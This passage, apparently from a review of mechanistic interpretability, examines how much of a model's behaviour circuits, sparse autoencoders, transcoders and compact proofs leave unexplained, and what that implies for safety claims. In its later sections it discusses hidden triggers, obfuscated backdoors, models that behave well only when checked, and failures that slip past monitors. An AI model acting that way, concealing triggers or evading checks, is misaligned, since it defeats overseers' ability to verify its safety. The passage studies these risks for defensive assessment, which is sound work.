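| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model seems to have the simpler circuit at 70%, but the adversarially trained model seems to have it at 90%. The ties are approximate because Elimadi tried only certain circuit sizes. The differences at 90% and 95%, however, are large and also appeared with other training settings and another body of text.

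For the ordinary model, 3% of the connections are enough for a faithfulness of 85%, but a faithfulness of 95% takes about half of them. Someone who stops at 85% or 90% therefore can't assume that what the circuit leaves out is minor. The result doesn't prove that half the network is involved, though, because the search may choose connections badly. Wu and Barez found that the same standard method needed about a quarter of a model's connections to do better than chance on some astronomy questions, and that a more thorough search found much smaller circuits.

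Large effects can also cancel out. Suppose four heads add 9, 3.6, −7 and −1.6 to the gap between the right name and the wrong one, for a total of 4, and the baseline is zero. A circuit containing only the second head has a gap of 3.6 and a faithfulness of 90%, although it omits the two heads with the largest effects. If the first head adds only 2 on an unusual prompt and the other heads add the same as before, the full network's gap becomes −3 and it outputs the wrong name, while the circuit still outputs the right one.

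Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the network's errors separately. This would reveal the omission if the test prompts included such a case. If they didn't, the circuit would still score 90%, and only a bound on the worst case could rule out the failure.

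## Measurements of unexplained variance in network activations

Faithfulness depends only on a network's outputs, but researchers can also measure how much of its internal activity they can explain. Most of these measurements use sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation, so a sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. The reconstruction error is the difference between the activation vector and this sum.

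### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose an activation is a list of three numbers. The autoencoder has a dictionary of directions, each of which is also a list of three numbers. It processes the activation in four steps:

1. It subtracts a fixed baseline close to the average activation. Suppose this leaves (4, 3, 1).
2. An encoder, which is a layer of artificial neurons, gives each direction a strength. Direction A, (0.8, 0.6, 0), gets 5, and direction B, (0, 0, 1), gets 1.
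3. The autoencoder keeps the largest strengths and sets the others to zero. If it may keep only one, it keeps A.
4. A decoder multiplies each remaining direction by its strength, adds up the results and restores the baseline. Here, 5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives (4, 3, 0).

The reconstruction error is (4, 3, 1) − (4, 3, 0) = (0, 0, 1). Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make such errors small over millions of activations. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is active, give it a label such as "taste sensations", and call it a feature. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan used activations of 3,584 numbers each and a dictionary of 14,336 directions, at most 64 of which were in use at a time.

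To compute the fraction of variance unexplained for lists of numbers, researchers add up the squares across each list. In the example, the squared error is 1 and the squared distance from the average is 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, so this activation would add 1 to the numerator and 26 to the denominator. If every activation had the same proportions, the fraction unexplained would be 1/26, or about 4%. Squaring makes large activations and large directions count far more than small ones.

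### When one direction has most of the variance

Some networks produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. Early neuron blocks produce these values, which cause later attention heads to attend to those tokens. A value 100 times larger than its neighbours can contribute 10,000 times as much variance, so a single direction can account for nearly all the variance.

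Let w be that direction's share of the variance. The total fraction unexplained is a weighted average:

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan found that it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives

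unexplained elsewhere ÷ total unexplained ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the correction is 1 ÷ 0.00112, or about 893. The autoencoders left 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, and 0.037% × 893 is 33%. They therefore explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside one direction. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models checked, but it requires a precise value of w. Rounding w to 0.999 would raise the correction to 1,000 and the result to 37%.

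| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total unexplained | Unexplained elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Judged by total variance, the Qwen autoencoders are about 180 times better than the Gemma ones. Outside the dominant direction, they are worse.

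The size of the problem also depends on how researchers preprocess the activations. OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 rescale each activation before encoding it. When Delisle and Tan scored one of these autoencoders on the original activations, the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total error, but on the rescaled activations it was 1.03 times. Explained variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both w and the preprocessing.

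Massive activations also distort ablation results. An autoencoder can build the dominant direction, say (1, 0), from two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), whose second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first removes part of the dominant direction and leaves a second coordinate of −0.6 that wasn't in the original activation. This damage makes the feature look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. A researcher who treated those 47 as parts of a mechanism would mostly be describing the result of one training run.

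To correct this problem, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell from 33% to 22% in Qwen, but by less than a twentieth of its value in the other models. The correction therefore reveals a large amount of unexplained variance but does little to reduce it.

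### Loss recovered

Attention depends on the dominant direction, and some of the variance in other directions may have no effect on the output. Researchers measure how reconstruction errors affect the network's performance by calculating the loss recovered, which is the share of the increase in loss caused by ablation that the reconstruction avoids.

For Qwen, the normal loss was 2.51 and the reconstruction raised it by 0.115, so the network gave the correct next token about 11% less probability, taking a geometric average. If setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 12.5, the loss recovered would be almost 99%. If a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 4.5, the same autoencoder would score 94%. A high percentage may therefore reflect a destructive ablation more than a good reconstruction.

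Variance explained and loss recovered can disagree because variance depends on the size of an error, while loss depends on how the error affects later layers. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, the autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, left less variance unexplained than those for Gemma-2-9B, both in total (2.0% against 6.7%) and outside the dominant direction (11% against 22%). Yet the Pythia reconstruction raised the loss by 0.176 and the Gemma one by only 0.080. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in much more than their autoencoders, but it shows that one measure can reveal little about the other.

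A small increase in loss can also correspond to a large drop in ability. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an autoencoder with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that running GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstructions gave the loss of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The last improvements in loss take a lot of computing power, so the unexplained part looks much larger in this comparison than when measured by loss recovered. Neither measure can rule out a rare behaviour that depends on the small part left unexplained.

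### What the error consists of

If the error consisted only of features that the dictionary was too small to include, a bigger dictionary would eventually remove it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this by splitting the error into the part that a fitted linear map could predict from the original activation, which they called linear error, and the rest, which they called nonlinear error.

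The three-number example shows why an error might be predictable. If the dictionary had no direction B, the error would always equal the third number in the activation, and a linear map could predict it exactly. If the dictionary had B but could use only one direction at a time, the reconstruction would omit the third number only when A was stronger, and no linear map could reproduce that switching.

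Engels and his colleagues used about 247,000 activations from Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1, along with autoencoders other researchers had released. Depending on the autoencoder, the linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. As dictionaries grew, the linear part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the same number of features was active at once, and shrank somewhat in other layers. Massive activations probably don't explain this result, because Delisle and Tan found that in the same families of released autoencoders, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% higher than the total.

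The nonlinear part of the error also affects the network's performance. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the network's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the part. A more powerful encoder reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Larger autoencoders also mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the remaining error is concentrated in particular passages of text.

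This is good evidence that bigger dictionaries alone won't explain everything. It is weaker evidence that part of the activity can't be explained at all, because the nonlinear part may be out of reach only for a method that adds up a few fixed directions. Allowing more features at once reduced the nonlinear part, but made the description longer and harder to read.

O'Neill and colleagues instead narrowed the subject, training autoencoders on 195,000 medical questions and answers and comparing them with general-purpose ones for the same Gemma 2 models. The medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more variance and recovered more of the loss. Their features were also more specific, with labels such as "infectious mononucleosis", while the general-purpose ones had features for words like "often" and "overall". The remaining error was smaller, but a larger share of it was nonlinear, which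 fits Engels and colleagues' account.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. The nonlinear remainder weakens that conclusion, because nobody knows what it does. Specializing also helps only if one knows in advance which domain matters. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on general text had no features for refusing requests, while autoencoders trained on chats did. Even a large dictionary can miss ordinary facts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

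### Error terms in attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network without describing how the network computed it. A transcoder comes closer to describing a mechanism, because it predicts a neuron block's output from its input, using a few features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

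The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every neuron block. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. Still, 50% is low for a transcoder with an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. Errors build up because each layer of the replacement works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

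To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model. They measured the transcoder's error at every layer and token and added it back as a fixed quantity. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. This model gives exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on that prompt, because the errors would differ on any other.

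An exact match is not evidence that the features explain anything. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also match exactly, because the error terms would then contain the whole output of every neuron block.

The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors, and its arrows show how much one node contributes to another. Arrows lead out of error nodes but not into them, so a researcher tracing a behaviour back towards the prompt has to stop on reaching an error node.

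Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. If a path has three steps and 20% of the input at each step comes from errors, completeness is 80% but replacement is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, completeness was 80% and replacement was 61%.

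Making the graphs readable leaves out still more, because Ameisen and colleagues do it by removing the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 87% with 236 nodes and 70% with 55.

The error nodes matter most when the prompt is unusual. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. An average error of 10% or 20% isn't reassuring if most of it falls on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

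The scores also don't cover whatever the method holds fixed. When asked to choose from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the model correctly answered "B". The graph showed that the model chose B because it had marked B as the correct answer, but not how it had worked out which answer was correct, because that happened in the frozen attention patterns. A graph with no error nodes could still omit this step. Anthropic's researchers have since developed a way to break down attention as well.

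Interventions are a better test than matching outputs. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local replacement model, made the corresponding changes in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect. The discrepancies grew over further layers. The graphs are useful for choosing which features to test, but much less reliable for predicting what a change early in the network will do to the output.

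### Newer tools and their scores

Open-source tools now let other researchers build these graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 95% and a replacement score of about 80% on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Both scores are higher than those of Ameisen and colleagues' representative graph, although *CLT-Forge*'s transcoders explained only 70–80% of the variance. A graph can therefore score well when a fifth or more of the variance is missing. The comparison doesn't show that the newer transcoders are better, because the models and prompts differ.

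Completeness may also depend on the prompt in ways that have little to do with understanding. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies autoencoders to whole turns in a conversation instead of single tokens. Across 300 conversations, both scores rose with conversation length, and the researchers don't yet know why.

A more radical method replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the trained autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance. Anthropic's *Natural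 Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that aren't in the text. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for general themes and try to confirm their findings by other methods.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether a good reconstruction requires a true description. Training normally starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from sensible guesses and another from guesses they had told Claude to make false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but only 7.6% of the first one's statements about the text were plausible, and 0.7% of the second one's. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance, 61%, but 64% of its statements about a text's theme were plausible.

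The researchers suspect that a few accurate details are enough to reconstruct most of an activation. Even when they told Claude to make its guesses false, it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction. The false statements may also vary systematically with the text, so the second copy can learn to decode them. In either case, a high score shows that the words contain information about the activation, but a person who reads them normally may get a false account of it.

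## Mathematical limits on inferring safety from a partial account

An account that explains 80% of the variance in a model's outputs may be enough for one conclusion about safety and useless for another. Suppose researchers have such an account of a language model that writes computer code. Someone deciding whether to release the model might want to rely on any of these claims:

| Conclusion | Example | What one must know about the remainder |
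|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model has a mechanism that detects opening quotation marks. | Almost nothing |
| Control | Ablating this part makes the model write insecure code less often. | That it will respond to the change as it did in tests |
| Rate | The model writes insecure code on fewer than one request in a million. | How often it changes the output |
| Absence | Nothing in the model makes it write insecure code when a certain company's name appears. | That no part of it does this on any input |

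A claim that a network contains a mechanism concerns only the part that researchers have explained, so it can be true no matter how much of the network remains unexplained. It can still be wrong, because a network can match a proposed algorithm without implementing it, as Sun and Toneva point out. Explaining more of the other neurons may not solve that problem.

A researcher tests whether a part controls a behavior by changing that part and running the whole network. The result includes the response of the parts she hasn't explained, such as backup heads taking over from ablated ones. She can therefore measure the effect without explaining those parts, but to predict it on new inputs she has to assume that they will respond in the same way. That assumption sometimes fails. For example, an intervention meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones in another sentence.

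Claims about how often a model writes insecure code, or that it never does, depend on what the unexplained parts of the model do. The claim that it never does is the hardest to establish, because a single exception refutes it. Establishing it from a partial account would require showing that, on every possible input, the unexplained parts make no further difference to whether the model writes insecure code, given what the explained parts do.

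### Rare behaviours and average error

Suppose an account predicts a model's output perfectly, except on a fraction p of inputs where a mechanism it omits shifts the output by M. The mean squared error is p × M². If the total variance is 1, then M is a number of standard deviations. With M = 10 and p = one in a million,

mean squared error = 0.000001 × 10² = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of the variance. The account explains 99.99%, yet in a billion queries the omitted mechanism would act about a thousand times. An account that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained has room for 2,000 mechanisms like this one, each with its own trigger.

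The same arithmetic also gives an upper limit on large errors. If a fraction q of inputs have errors of M or more, those inputs alone contribute at least q × M² to the mean squared error. Therefore

share of inputs with an error of M or more ≤ mean squared error ÷ M².

This is a form of Chebyshev's inequality. With 20% of the variance unexplained and M = 10, the limit is 0.2 ÷ 100, or one input in 500, which allows two million large errors in a billion queries. To lower the limit to one in a billion, an account would have to explain 99.99999% of the variance. If an error of 2 were enough to make a safe output dangerous, the unexplained share would have to be another 25 times smaller.

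These limits are pessimistic because they allow for any pattern of errors. If the errors followed a bell curve, an account that left 20% unexplained would almost never be off by 10. But the average doesn't show which pattern the errors follow, and the one-in-a-million mechanism reaches the Chebyshev limit exactly. Massive activations show that the numbers inside networks can be very far from a bell curve.

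The inequality holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the inputs researchers used to measure the error. It also requires the true mean squared error, and researchers have only an estimate from a sample. If they test 10,000 prompts, there is a 99% chance that a one-in-a-million trigger never comes up. In this example they would then measure an error of zero and calculate a limit of zero. They also cannot use the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder here, because it measures error in activations, not outputs.

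### What clean tests can show

Researchers can also limit a failure rate without any account of the mechanism. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean tests, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three thousand clean tests support a limit of one in a thousand, and three million support one in a million.

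This standard is hard for a partial account to beat. The account that left 20% unexplained gave a limit of one in 500, and 1,500 tests without a failure would support the same limit.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, that the inputs are drawn from the same distribution as in actual use, and that the model does not behave differently because someone is testing it. It also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. If she recognizes only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

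Both limits also assume that no one is looking for the failures. Suppose three million clean tests have correctly shown that a trigger appears in fewer than one in a million queries. Someone then finds the trigger and shares it online, and it now appears in one query in 10,000. A billion queries will produce 100,000 failures, because the tests measured only how common the trigger was before it spread.

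No number of clean tests can establish that a network has no hidden trigger, and there may be networks for which inspecting the weights can't establish it either. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible. It would let someone rewrite any program, including a neural network, so that no observer with realistic computing power could learn more from the finished code than from the program's outputs. Inspecting the weights of such a network would not reveal a hidden trigger. The argument rules out an inspection method that works for every network, but inspection could still work for a typical one, because ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate networks in this way. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structures as training creates them.

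### Proofs that use a mechanism

A proof can cover every possible input, so its result doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled. The simplest way to prove how well a network performs is to run it on every input and count the mistakes, but for a large model this would take longer than the age of the universe. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether understanding a network's mechanism makes a shorter proof possible.

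Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check one by one. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of them right.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 40, 12, 39, 7, about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39, so the network outputs 40.

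Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

The program has to assign the parts of the network that a proof doesn't analyse whatever values would make the network perform worst. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

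They wrote 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
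| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The same, with cruder estimates of how two parts combine | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if neither extra 12s nor extra 39s can make the network answer wrongly, a mixture of the two can't either. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

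Using a little of the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the bound by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowered the bound by 25 points. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be higher when the explanation fitted the network better, meaning that the network's attention depended almost entirely on a number's size. Researchers can therefore use a proof to judge an explanation, because leaving out something important will usually give a poor bound.

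The bounds are modest evidence of safety. The cubic proof allows mistakes on about 787,000 inputs, but the networks make only about 13,000. Sixty-four error-free random tests would support the same limit, though only with 95% confidence. A guarantee of 95.3% average accuracy also doesn't rule out a trigger that affects one input in a million, and an adversary can choose from the inputs that the proof doesn't cover.

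### How small errors compound

Short proofs lose accuracy largely because small unexplained errors add up. Suppose a network's output includes 10,000 unexplained contributions, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Their total is typically about 1 in size if their signs are unrelated, because most of them cancel, but 100 if they all have the same sign. A network whose right answer leads by 5 will almost always be correct, but nobody can prove it without ruling out the case where the signs all match.

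Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. Replacing the product with a simple approximation introduced only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They could have shown that the errors don't combine this way by multiplying out the matrices in full, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work.

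They suspect that for many networks, there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a small remainder won't be enough for a short proof. One would also have to know how the remainder's pieces combine, and they can combine in far more ways in a model with dozens of layers.

### How far proofs have reached

Later work has improved the explanations and broadened the kinds of guarantee. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained to combine symmetries, such as the rotations of a solid shape. The paper turns its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and the proof based on its own explanation gives higher bounds with less computation. Comparing proofs in this way helps researchers choose between explanations, since several incompatible ones can pass tests that use interchange interventions.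 Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a test of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, come closer to proving absence. They call a model "overwhelmed" by a piece of text if no text a user adds after it, up to a certain length, can change the output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens, so testing them all is impossible. Their algorithm can sometimes prove that a model is overwhelmed, in time that grows roughly as the cube of the number of added tokens. They tested it on a one-layer transformer which had a neuron block and the usual normalization, unlike the transformers of Gross and colleagues. The guarantee is strong but narrow, because developers seldom want a model whose output users can't change.

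For networks that process images, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes ways to find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This guarantee rules out disagreements that an average faithfulness score can hide, but only for inputs inside the region.

The transformers in these proofs have only one layer, so they are far simpler than even the small version of GPT-2.

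### Estimates without proof

ARC is trying to avoid the worst-case assumptions that make proofs so weak. Its researchers want to estimate how often a model will fail by reasoning about its structure, without proving that the estimate is right. For the 10,000 small contributions, they would presume that the signs are unrelated and estimate a total of about 1, unless they found evidence in the network against this. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, poses nearly the same task as Gross and colleagues, but the goal is to estimate the average probability that a network gives to the largest number, without guaranteeing that the true value is at least that high.

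ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of the possible gains. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each has a probability of one in a million, and they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

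The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they have the same cause, such as one unusual phrase in the prompt, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Trusting the estimate therefore requires knowing that nothing in the network links the conditions, which is itself a claim of absence. ARC answers that any such link is part of the network's structure, so a good enough explanation of the network would include it.

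ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network almost always outputs 0 rather than 1, but a researcher tries a hundred random inputs and gets 1 each time. Ordinary statistics would suggest that the output is nearly always 1. A mechanistic estimator would include the hundred known outputs but leave its estimate for all other inputs unchanged until it was given a structural explanation for the unexpected results. This seems perverse as a way to learn about the world, but it makes more sense for assessing a model that might have learned to behave well whenever someone is checking.

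ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, there is a mechanistic method that estimates average behaviour at least as accurately as random testing with the same amount of computation. The method also receives an explanation of the particular network. This explanation has to be usable by an algorithm, but it can be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read. ARC's aim therefore differs from that of most interpretability research, which seeks explanations that people can understand.

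### Estimating very rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would output a particular token after random text of one of eight kinds, such as computer code or English words. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so the token would usually never appear in ordinary sampling.

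The more successful methods used importance sampling, which samples the rare event more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a certain word, and a model fails on a tenth of the prompts that contain it. The failure rate is one in a million. If a researcher puts the word in half of her prompts, the model fails on 5% of them, or about 3,300 times in 65,536 runs. She has made the word 50,000 times more common, so she divides 5% by 50,000 to recover the original rate of one in a million.

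This works only if the search finds the word. Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the behaviour, so it will probably miss a well-hidden trigger.

They also tried activation extrapolation because it doesn't need an example of the failure. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the token. Importance sampling was generally more accurate than activation extrapolation, but both beat ordinary sampling.

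This version's weakness is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y is x². The two are uncorrelated, but y is 0 only when x is 0. The combination x = 1 and y = 0 is therefore impossible, yet treating x and y as independent gives it a probability of one in nine.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this method does tend to overestimate rare events, while importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest ones. They propose approaching the event in stages, starting with a population of activations, keeping those closest to producing the token, making variations of them and repeating. If a tenth are kept at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The estimate is reliable only if the variations resemble activations that real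 inputs would produce.

Which method did best depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalized each kind of error. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating is safer when the failure would be catastrophic, since an underestimate may lead someone to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate may waste an auditor's time.

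These experiments are far from estimating the chance that a chatbot will help with an attack. The rare event was a single output token, the models were small, and the researchers had the exact procedure for generating the inputs. A real estimate would also need a program that recognizes catastrophic outputs, and a model more capable than that program might learn to fool it.

### From random networks to trained ones

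ARC's strongest published result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), covers only untrained networks with random weights, made entirely of neuron blocks. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

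On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling using between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was greatest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. It beat every alternative the researchers tried for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million. With eight hidden layers, however, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

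The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm tracks the simplest correlations and ignores most of the complicated ones. Ignoring them is safe when the weights are random, but training can make particular complicated correlations important. A hidden trigger could easily be one of these. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which correlations to track, and to build up that advice during training.

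Doubt remains even for random networks. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. jamesrahenry reports on a personal blog that running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs was still the best approach in the first phase.

The largest trained network that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. The smallest has 10 weights and is trained to identify the smaller of two numbers. For some inputs, it compares the numbers using weights that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the numbers are nearly equal. Using an account of the mechanism that left almost nothing out, the researchers calculated from this difference an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.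 Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The next network they studied closely has 432 weights and must find the second-largest of ten numbers. They could explain 5 of its 16 neurons fairly well, for instance as tracking the largest number so far. But most of the other neurons had denser connections. The researchers also didn't work out how their approximations affected the result, so they couldn't turn their partial account into a good estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy. ARC says matching random sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

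In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, says it is very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has a good explanation. But he sees a less than even chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time.

### Whether engineers need proof

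An obvious objection is that engineers rarely prove that their designs are safe. They test samples of steel, calculate loads with simplified equations and add a safety margin, and few bridges collapse. Christiano makes a related point about physics, where explanations agree well with experiments although nobody has proved that they must. On this view, requiring a proof about a language model, or an account that leaves almost nothing unexplained, holds it to a standard that no other technology meets.

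The reply holds for many conclusions. Claims of presence and control don't need a proof, and neither do claims about fairly common, fairly harmless failures. A developer who can accept one minor mistake in 10,000 answers needs about 30,000 tests without a mistake and a reasonable idea of how people will use the model.

The argument from engineering is less convincing for rare and serious failures, because engineers rely on facts about steel that have no counterpart in networks. A beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 10, so one test covers every lighter load, but a good answer to one prompt doesn't guarantee a good answer to a similar one. For example, the small code-writing model closed short lists correctly but failed on longer ones. Some users also search for prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, whereas the wind load on a bridge doesn't depend on where its weakest bolt is.

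ARC's researcher adds that training has adjusted a model's weights to make its behaviour look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has adjusted nature in that way. ARC is therefore willing to use samples to learn what kinds of prompt people send, but not to learn how the model will behave.

Engineers also protect against rare failures by adding independent safeguards. If a model would fail a thousand times in a billion queries, and a monitor catches 99% of failures, only ten get through. But this calculation, like the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, assumes independence. If the prompts that make the model fail also tend to disguise the failure, the monitor may miss most failures. Developers can check for this by deliberately causing failures in as many ways as they can think of and counting how many the monitor catches. This test doesn't require a proof or a complete account of the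 network, but it covers only the kinds of failure they manage to produce.

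## How partial accounts have been used in safety assessments

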